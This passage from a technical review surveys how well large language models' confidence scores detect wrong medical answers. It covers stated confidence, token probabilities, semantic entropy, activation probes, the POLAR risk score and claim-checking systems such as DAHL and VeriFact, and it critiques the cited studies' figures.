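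Much of this is due to higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was right 90.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, almost the same as the 0.096 it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the 0.114 it would have got that way. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether a doctor could use the ratings to find errors.

Limited evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence in a medical answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between stated confidence and correctness for GPT-5, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, and the estimated correlations were slightly negative. The p-values imply that each model answered only about 100 questions, which is too few to rule out a weak positive correlation.

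*Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (Gu, Wyss et al., 2026) tries to resolve contradictory results on explicit and implicit confidence. It finds that calibration improves as models develop, and that implicit confidence now matches or beats explicit confidence.

### Biomedical text and medical images

Exam questions are a favourable test because they list the options and one of them is right. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (De Oliveira, Garber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the 13 datasets of BLURB, a benchmark of biomedical language tasks such as extracting the population and outcome of a trial from a paper. An answer to such a task can be partly right, for example when a model finds three of four drug names, so the study introduced Flex-ECE, a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that accounts for partly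 correct answers.

The average error was 42.0% for stated confidence and 27.3% for sample agreement. A hybrid of the two did worse than either alone, with an error of 44.2%. Errors varied by task, from 23.9% for extracting trial details to 46.6% for identifying relations between things named in a text. Recalibration against known answers reduced the best average errors to between 0.1% and 4.1%.

At least two of the researchers, Rodrigo de Oliveira and Shantina Hwang, work for the health data company IQVIA. In *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?* (2025), they and a colleague promote an IQVIA toolkit that scores how trustworthy model outputs are, partly by checking whether they are consistent. The company therefore has an interest in showing that models need such scores.

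Models that read images are overconfident too. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it is abnormal. Average confidence, measured by agreement among 20 replies, exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were no less overconfident. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 56% to 65% between its smallest and largest versions, but the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at about 30 points.

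Byun and colleagues tried more than eight ways of getting a confidence score, including asking the model to reason first, warning it of a penalty for errors, and asking in several stages. None consistently improved calibration. Asking for several guesses, which had worked well for Tian and colleagues, helped somewhat. On questions without listed options, it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence in the mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.356. Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability, cut it to 0.042.

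Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second signal, which measures how much altering the image changes the model's output. A model that gives the same answer regardless may not be using the image. Adding this signal raised the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open questions from 0.614 to 0.742. The average gain across all models and question types was about 0.05.

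Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about prompting in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*. They challenged a model's answer or asked the model to explain it, then gave the exchange to a second language model, which set a new confidence score. This cut ECE by about 40% on average, but ECE was still between 0.14 and 0.26, and AUROC only reached 0.55 to 0.59. Because the second model set the new scores, the result does not show that the right prompt makes a model a good judge of its own answers.

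Good calibration on text may not carry over to images. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.340 for the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated in its first reply on ultrasound cases, compared with 0.060 for the same model in the exam study. Training a model to state better confidence may also not be enough for the hardest cases. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), two small models trained this way still could not separate right answers from wrong ones on image questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning.

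### Hidden probabilities and long answers

Token probability is the better score on exam questions, but many doctors can't get it. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the models' programming interfaces did not supply token probabilities at the time of the study, in mid-2024. Ordinary chat windows don't show token probabilities either. A hospital that buys a product from a vendor would get them only if both the model's developer and the vendor passed them on.

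Even with full access to a model, no single token's probability shows whether a long answer is true. For example, a model might recommend a treatment in 20 tokens and get the dose wrong. If it gave the dose a probability of 40% and every other token 99%, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 95%. A correct recommendation of the same length might include six tokens with a probability of 50%, because other wordings would have done equally well. If the remaining tokens are again at 99%, its average is 81%, so the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one.

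The medical exam study shows a mild version of this problem. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored the whole reply instead of the answer letter, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77, although most of the reply was a fixed template. Models that reason before answering are a further difficulty, because once the reasoning has settled on option C, the model may be nearly certain to write the letter C even if the reasoning was wrong.

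One workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the token probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with GPT-4o mini on 5,000 trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.85. But the typical answer was two words long. A longer answer, such as a treatment plan, can be right about the drug and wrong about the dose, and one probability for the whole answer doesn't show which part to check. The method also requires token probabilities, so it still can't be used with models that don't provide them.

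A model can always be asked to state its confidence, but this seems to work poorly for long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) examined long answers to scientific questions and found that models without special training in reasoning mostly gave one of a few high scores, which had no visible relationship with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better. Another option that does not need token probabilities is to sample several answers and compare them.

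### How readers judge an answer

Most readers see no confidence score and have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this, using 301 participants recruited online in the United States. They read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and the short-answer questions from TriviaQA. The table compares the participants' estimates with confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities.

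| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Participants usually overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities contained useful information that the explanations left out. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging multiple-choice answers about it.

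The team then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Readers trusted the less certain versions less. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

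Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may contribute to this problem, because people prefer detailed explanations and the training rewards what they prefer. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Readers' AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 when the researchers kept only the ratings in which an uncertain phrase accompanied a low token probability or a confident phrase accompanied a high one. These figures exaggerate the gain because the researchers chose the probability cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, however, the AUROC still averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.589 for the original explanations.

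Better wording helped readers recognize more often that the model was probably wrong, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough to choose better ones. A doctor warned about a doubtful answer could look it up or order a test, but the study did not test doctors at work.

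## Sampling several answers and comparing their meaning

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein, KRAS G12C. A model asked for the drug's target may answer correctly on one run and name KRAS G12D, a different mutation, on the next. Each answer sounds certain, but the disagreement shows that the model is unsure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to introduce a score for how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning.

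### From ten answers to one number

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues have a model answer the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its token probabilities unscaled. They also have it answer once at a temperature of 0.1, where it nearly always selects the most probable tokens, and they mark that answer as right or wrong.

A language model then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. "500 mg" and "500 mg twice a day" go in separate groups because only the second says how often to take the dose. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

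Next, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. An answer's probability comes from multiplying its token probabilities, with an adjustment so that long answers don't score low merely for their length. The method rescales the group totals to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, a standard measure of spread:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

Here $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. If the token probabilities are hidden, a "discrete" version estimates $P(C_i)$ as the share of the ten answers that fall in group $i$. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

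Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug, and seven of the ten answers say 5 mg, two say 10 mg and one says 50 mg. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Sample agreement in this example is 70%. Entropy also depends on how the other answers divide. If the remaining three had all been 10 mg, entropy would be 0.61, and if they had been three different doses, it would be 0.94. Neither agreement nor entropy is the probability that 5 mg is correct. To learn how often answers with an entropy of 0.80 are wrong, a hospital would need to test the model on questions with known answers.

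Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television company had launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Medical answers often differ in how specific they are too. For example, one may name a class of drugs and another a drug in that class. Whether the difference matters depends on what the doctor wanted to know.

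### How well it finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. One set, BioASQ, contains life-science questions from an annual competition. The others covered trivia, general knowledge, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models gave one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each set. The researchers withheld the reference passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few errors to study when they could read them.

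The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Model sees its sampled answers and judges the main one; the score is the token probability of "true" | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of token probabilities, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
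| Embedding regression | Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. In one biomedical example, the largest Llama 2 model gave four different descriptions of the function of a protein called STARD10 in four answers, so the method correctly flagged the model's main answer as unreliable.

These tests count every wrong answer, including errors that the model repeats each time, which the method is not designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call the results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, the errors that change from run to run. The AUROC for all errors is more useful to a hospital, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether or not the model would repeat it. The comparison also used models from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size,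 so semantic entropy may have a smaller lead on newer models.

Longer answers need extra steps because a model can present the same facts in a different order each time. If it writes a paragraph about a patient twice, it may start with the family history once and the medication the next time. Farquhar and colleagues tested a way to handle this on 21 biographies written by GPT-4. Their program split each biography into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program measured how much these answers and the original claim differed in meaning. On 150 claims, this method distinguished true from false better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. However, a hospital summary with 60 facts would need 180 new answers, even with only one question per fact.

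### Tests on clinical questions

Savage and colleagues compared confidence scores on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Testoni and Calixto report that agreement between sampled answers had better discrimination and calibration in that study than the other methods, including token probability and stated confidence, though its calibration was still imperfect. The study did not compare medical specialties, and the models it tested are now old.

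Testoni and Calixto's own test of ten open models on exam questions filled some of these gaps. They compared semantic entropy with two scores based on token probabilities and with the model's stated confidence, which they asked for in a separate step after the answer. Each question had four options, so they could group the ten sampled answers by the option chosen. They shuffled the options every time so that a model that tended to choose the first one would seem inconsistent.

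Semantic entropy did best overall, and most of the scores that need only one answer did poorly on both AUROC and calibration. The table shows semantic entropy's results for seven of the models in a repeat of the main experiment at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
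| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |

At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek-R1 had the best AUROC of the ten models but the worst calibration error. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar mismatch in the main experiment, so which model showed it most clearly depended on the temperature. Medical training did not improve AUROC, which was slightly lower for both medical models than for the general Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

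Semantic entropy was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the types of question that models got wrong more often. OpenBioLLM answered 71.5% of questions about procedures and operations correctly, the most of any model, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on those questions.

The AUROC also varied by specialty. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science. Some of this variation is probably chance, because GPT-4.1 got only about six of the 106 psychology questions wrong. In speech and language pathology, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Every model did badly in that specialty, with accuracies between 27% and 35% on questions with four options, so the questions themselves may be flawed.

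Testoni and Calixto conclude that the OpenAI models were well calibrated but poor at ranking. The claim about calibration is doubtful. For GPT-4.1 in speech and language pathology, they report an average of 0.016 for ECE and the Brier score. A model that is right 31% of the time and can't rank its answers would have a Brier score of at least about 0.21, so an average of 0.016 is impossible.

### Filtering answers about radiology images

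A hospital could also use semantic entropy to withhold answers. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about radiology images. They sampled 15 answers to each question and discarded questions whose answers had entropy above a threshold. With the stricter of their two main thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the remaining 334. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 499 questions remaining.

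Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from dropping the hardest kinds of question. In the larger of the two datasets, the model named the type of scan correctly 81.6% of the time but identified abnormalities only 13.6% of the time. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan and 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. Choosing the same number of questions of each kind at random would still have raised accuracy to about 69%, so only about 7 of the 25 percentage points came from telling right answers from wrong ones within each kind of question. A radiologist could get much of the remaining improvement by never asking the model about abnormalities, but radiologists seldom need help identifying the type of scan.

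The threshold was also less strict than it sounds, because Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms and their 0.3 equals 0.69 nats. The dose example, split seven, two and one, has an entropy of 0.80 nats and would fail. But if nine of 15 answers gave one diagnosis and the other six all gave another, the entropy would be 0.67 nats and the answer would pass.

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but its answers varied less, so 50% more questions passed the same threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training can make a model's answers more uniform than its accuracy justifies. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model and each clinical use.

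### Errors the model repeats

The filter kept 31 of the questions about abnormalities for GPT-4.1 because the model's answers to them largely agreed, but the model got 28 of them wrong. Semantic entropy, like sample agreement, can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." If the model that recommended tetracycline to a pregnant woman did so in all ten samples, the semantic entropy of its answers would be 0.

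Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as repeated if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a larger share of the total. If the same is true of today's best models, sampling will miss a larger share of their errors than the 2024 results suggest.

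Tan and colleagues also measured how well several methods detect each kind of error. The table shows their published AUROCs, averaged over four models and the two question sets. A probe here is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
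| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy did poorly on repeated errors almost by definition. Those wrong answers have an entropy near 0, while some right answers vary a little, so the wrong ones look more certain. Every other method also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative. Even a model's activations contain less evidence of an error when the model makes it consistently.

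The second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. The second model only needs to read the first model's answer, which a probe on the second model's activations then scores. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B. A hospital could therefore try using an open model to check answers from a closed one. Tan and colleagues tested only open models, and their questions were not clinical, so the gain might be smaller in a hospital. Models trained on the same outdated guideline would presumably share its errors.

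### The cost of sampling, and cheaper substitutes

Sampling five to ten answers makes each question five to ten times as expensive. Yarin Gal, senior author of the semantic entropy paper, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, and the time at about six seconds if all the requests run in parallel.

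Sampling the 15 answers cost only $0.11 of that. The other $0.61 paid for comparing their meanings, because the researchers checked every answer against every other one in both directions, which takes 210 checks. With the shortcut that Farquhar and colleagues use, 15 answers that all agree would need only 28. The sampling can also be reduced. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

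Some methods need only one answer. Testoni and Calixto took the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1-32B, and measured its length, the number of questions the model asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". They fitted a simple formula to these measurements on 40% of the medical questions and tested it on the rest. In the common specialties, it came close to semantic entropy on both AUROC and calibration. But the formula doesn't transfer between models, because frequent use of "Wait" lowered the estimated chance of a right answer for DeepSeek-R1 and raised it for s1.1-32B. The method also requires the full reasoning, which was not available for the OpenAI models in the study.

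Other substitutes use the model's activations. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict from the activations at a single token whether that entropy was high or low. The trained probe adds almost no computation and needs at most one answer. It can also work from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

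These probes can be trained without the correct answers, which would suit a hospital with many questions and few experts to mark them. On question sets that included BioASQ, they also did better on new kinds of question than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. They were still less accurate than full sampling, and because they learn to predict semantic entropy, they probably miss repeated errors too.

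For long answers, probes can do better than sampling. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. For training examples, they had models write detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and each name or date receives the highest score among its tokens.

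On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. The tests included HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did less well on long ones. A detector trained on exam questions may therefore do less well on discharge summaries.

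Later work supports this finding. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), a simple probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 on long text, while the entropy of single tokens scored 0.51, about chance. A model with web search made the labels, much as in the earlier work, so this evidence is not fully independent. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also work on quantised models, whose internal numbers are rounded to save memory. Hospitals that run a model on their own computers may well use a quantised one.

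Errors in the labels make these results less certain. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The true AUROC of a probe trained and scored on such labels could be somewhat higher or lower than the measured one.

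Labels based only on whether something exists can also miss medical errors. A web search can show that a cited trial doesn't exist, but tetracycline is a real drug, so such a label would mark it as supported even if it were recommended to the wrong patient. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the probes seem to pick up more than invented names. However, the researchers did not test whether the probes detect a real drug recommended to the wrong patient.

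## Checking answers against outside sources: the POLAR risk score

Sampling misses errors that a model makes every time, but checking its answers against a drug database or a rule written by an expert may still reveal them. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning for Estimating Large Language Model Errors*, used such sources to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong. They call this estimate POLAR, short for Pareto optimal learning assessed risk.

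The Microsoft researchers argued that nobody had a systematic and efficient way to estimate this probability. They thought that questioning a model repeatedly took a lot of computation and gave results biased by the model itself, and that token probabilities were poorly calibrated, particularly after RLHF.

### How the score works

The method needs questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In one test, the model reads a passage from a biomedical paper that mentions a chemical and a disease, and answers whether the chemical causes the disease. A program reduces the model's response to "yes" or "no".

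Other sources then provide answers to the same question. One is the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which lists known relations between chemicals and diseases. Others are short expert-written rules, such as one that returns "no" if the text describes the disease as improving. Each rule applies only to some passages, and its answers are often wrong. Weak supervision means training a model on easily obtained, error-prone answers like these instead of answers that people have checked.

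Zhao and colleagues use all these answers, including the language model's, to train a small model called $h$. It reads the passage and gives each possible answer a probability. For each source that answered, the training adds a penalty of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability $h$ gave to that source's answer. The training does not use the correct answers. Afterwards, the risk that the language model is wrong about a passage $x$ is

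$$\text{risk}=1-h(x)[\text{answer}]$$

where $h(x)[\text{answer}]$ is the probability $h$ gives to the language model's answer. If GPT-4 answers "yes" and $h$ gives "yes" a probability of 40%, the risk is 60%.

Computing this score for a new passage does not use the database or the rules, because $h$ has already learned from them. The score therefore takes little computation, but a relation added to the database does not affect it until the hospital retrains $h$.

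### An invented example

Suppose the training text includes this invented sentence: "Nausea was present on admission and eased two days after the patient started ondansetron." Ondansetron treats nausea, so the correct answer to "Did ondansetron cause the nausea?" is "no". The table shows invented answers from the language model and from four sources of the kinds Zhao and colleagues used.

| Source | Does the drug cause the disease? |
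|---|---|
| Language model | Yes |
| Rule: the drug and disease appear close together | Yes |
| Database: the drug treats the disease | No |
| Rule: the disease improved | No |
| Rule: the patient already had the disease | No |

If $h$ gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the total penalty is

$$-2\ln q-3\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q=2/5$, so the language model's "yes" has a risk of 60%.

For a single sentence, this is the same as counting votes. But $h$ is trained on many sentences and tends to treat similar wording alike. If several sources usually answer "no" when a disease "eased", $h$ may also give a high risk to a "yes" about a disease that "subsided", even if no rule contains that word.

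### Why fixed weights fail, and what Pareto optimality adds

A simpler approach would be to give every source a fixed weight and add up the votes, but it is hard to choose the language model's weight. If its vote counted five times in the example, "yes" would win by six to three. Its answer would also prevail in most other disagreements, which would hide its errors. If its vote counted for very little, crude rules such as the one about closeness would decide many cases and wrongly flag correct answers.

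Zhao and colleagues instead treat the average penalty for each source as a separate goal. They call $h$ Pareto optimal if no other version of it could lower the penalty for one source without raising the penalty for another. Many versions can meet this condition, so the training also needs a formula that combines the penalties into one number. The main formula, the quadratic aggregator, adds up the penalties for each passage and squares the total:

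$$G=\Bigl(\sum_j \ell_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the penalty for source $j$, which is zero if the source gave no answer. Squaring gives more influence to passages with a large total penalty, such as those where several sources contradict the language model.

Suppose $h$ can't distinguish between ten sentences. For eight of them, only the language model answered, and it answered "yes". The other two each have the five votes in the table. With a plain sum, $h$ would give "yes" a probability of 67%, its share of all 18 votes, and the risk would be 33%. With the squared sum, the probability of "yes" would be about 49% and the risk 51%. Squaring gives more weight to the two sentences with conflicting votes, which helps if the sources are right and does harm otherwise.

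Zhao and colleagues prove that their training approximates a Pareto optimum, but this doesn't guarantee that the risk matches the true error rate. A version of $h$ that copied the language model exactly would also be Pareto optimal, because any change would raise the penalty for disagreeing with the language model, yet it would give every answer a risk of zero.

The paper also notes that duplicating a source does not affect whether a given $h$ is Pareto optimal. But a duplicated source counts twice in the squared sum, so it can still change which $h$ training finds. For sources that largely repeat each other, the paper suggests adjusting the weights.

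### Results on chemicals, diseases and proteins

Zhao and colleagues tested POLAR with three OpenAI models on four public datasets with existing rules. Two of the datasets are biomedical. One has the chemical–disease questions, and the other has questions about which of ten relations holds between a chemical and a protein. GPT-4's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false relations, was 74% on the first and 42% on the second.

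The table compares the ECE of POLAR's estimated risks with that of three other ways of combining the same sources. Majority vote uses the share of sources that agree. Snorkel estimates how reliable each source is, and WeaSEL trains a neural network to weight the sources separately for each passage.

| Question | Language model | POLAR | Snorkel | WeaSEL | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
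| Chemical–disease | GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.145 |
| Chemical–disease | GPT-3.5 | 0.046 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
| Chemical–protein | GPT-4 | 0.035 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| Chemical–protein | GPT-3.5 | 0.048 | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.282 |

POLAR had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4 on a general language task, where Snorkel was slightly better.

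The outside sources were essential for the biomedical questions. When the researchers trained $h$ on GPT-4's answers alone, its ECE on chemical–protein relations rose from 0.035 to 0.216. Because of the cost, they tested repeated sampling only with GPT-3.5 on chemical–disease relations, where its ECE was 0.447, much worse than POLAR's. If the sampling estimates were too high at every confidence level, GPT-3.5 was right at most 55% of the time, so it had little knowledge of these relations.

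For GPT-4's answers on chemical–disease relations, Zhao and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.89 between risk score and error rate, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They do not report AUROC. The $R^2$ appears to compare groups of answers, which makes a close fit much easier to get than with single answers. Nearly all the answers with the very highest scores were wrong, so the score does separate some errors from the rest.

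The squared sum accounts for only a small part of POLAR's advantage over the other methods, despite what the method's name suggests. Across all 12 combinations, POLAR's average ECE was 0.046 with the squared sum and 0.063 with a plain sum, while Snorkel, the best of the other methods, averaged 0.164. When the researchers replaced $h$ with simpler classifiers, the plain sum did better than the squared one.

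### Asking again when the risk is high

Answers with high risk scores can go to a human reviewer or back to the model. Zhao and colleagues sent high-risk answers about chemical–disease relations back to GPT-4. In one version, they asked the model whether it was sure. In the other, they also gave it the evidence from the database and rules.

When the researchers asked again about every answer, the error rate fell for answers with a risk score above about 0.5 and rose slightly for those with lower scores. They then asked again only about answers scoring above 0.5, which improved GPT-4's performance, especially when it received the evidence. With the evidence, GPT-4 did better than the best specialised model trained on correct answers. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold after seeing its effect on the same task, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

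### What POLAR needs

POLAR can't score a treatment plan, because a plan has no fixed set of possible answers. POLAR also needs usable sources, which may not exist for a new drug or a rare disease. Experts had already written the rules for these datasets, but a hospital with a new kind of question would have to write its own rules.

The tested models date from 2023 or earlier, and a stronger model could make the same sources less useful. Suppose a rule is wrong on about 20% of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are independent of the language model's. If the model is wrong 26% of the time, it is the one that is wrong in 58% of their disagreements. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, this falls to 8%, and the other 92% of disagreements are false alarms.

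This may not make the method fail, since $h$ learns from many sources at once. POLAR worked well on spam messages (ECE 0.014, $R^2$ 0.98), where GPT-4 was already almost perfect. But recognizing spam doesn't require medical knowledge, so biomedical rules might not work as well for checking a strong model's answers.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer has no fixed set of alternatives, but each claim in it has two, because a source either supports the claim or doesn't. Many systems therefore split the text into individual claims and check each one.

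Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *DAHL* to measure hallucination in long biomedical answers. They had GPT-4 write questions from 2,519 research papers and kept 8,573 that made sense without the paper. GPT-4o split each model's response into claims, and a web-search model from the company Perplexity judged each claim true or false. The DAHL score is the share of true claims, averaged over responses.

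GPT-4o scored 0.94, compared with 0.90 for Qwen-2 72B, the best open model. The comparison favours GPT-4o because the researchers used base versions of the open models. When asked how common a rare malformation is in newborns, one model continued as if writing a research paper, describing a hospital study of 215,077 births by unnamed "authors". A checker that sees one claim at a time can't identify the study.

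Two people scored 99 responses by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automated ones, so the automated score accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. The scores may differ partly because people used the surrounding sentences to interpret a claim, while the checker was given each claim alone and more often labelled it false or unknown. A single "unknown" label removed the whole response from the DAHL score, so the published scores leave out some of the responses that are hardest to check.

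### A model as its own source

Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tried to check claims without an outside source. In their method, two-phase verification, a model answers a medical question, explains its answer step by step, and then writes a question about each step. For a claim that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal blood cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload, it might write a question about what condition these cells usually indicate.

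The model answers each such question twice, once without the claim in its prompt and once with it. If the two answers differ in meaning, the claim counts as inconsistent. The uncertainty of the original answer is the share of its claims that are inconsistent.

On three sets of medical questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.586 with two Llama 2 models, compared with 0.533 for semantic entropy. Neither was much better than chance. The smaller model answered only 30% of the questions in one exam set correctly, so it often lacked the knowledge to check its own claims.

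Wu, Yu and Zhou then let the model search Wikipedia, but the passages it retrieved often had little to do with the question. They recommend using medical textbooks and research papers instead.

### Checking a summary against the patient's record

The natural source for checking a hospital summary is the patient's own record. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks each claim in a summary against that record. They tested it on 100 patients from a Boston hospital, using the doctors' summaries and new ones written by Llama 3.1 70B.

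VeriFact uses the same Llama model to split both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes. Llama then classifies the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one summary, the reason for putting a patient on a ventilator was worsening septic shock. In the notes, the reason was a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

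To test these judgments, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. The labelling took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, one person would need almost two and a half hours to check a hospital summary with 60 facts, rather than the 20 minutes in the earlier example.

The table compares VeriFact with the clinicians on the summaries written by Llama. The last column is calculated from the published agreement between clinicians.

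| Unit checked | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the consensus | Average clinician's agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claim | 88.5% | 88.8% | About 94% |
| Sentence | 84.7% | 92.7% | About 92% |

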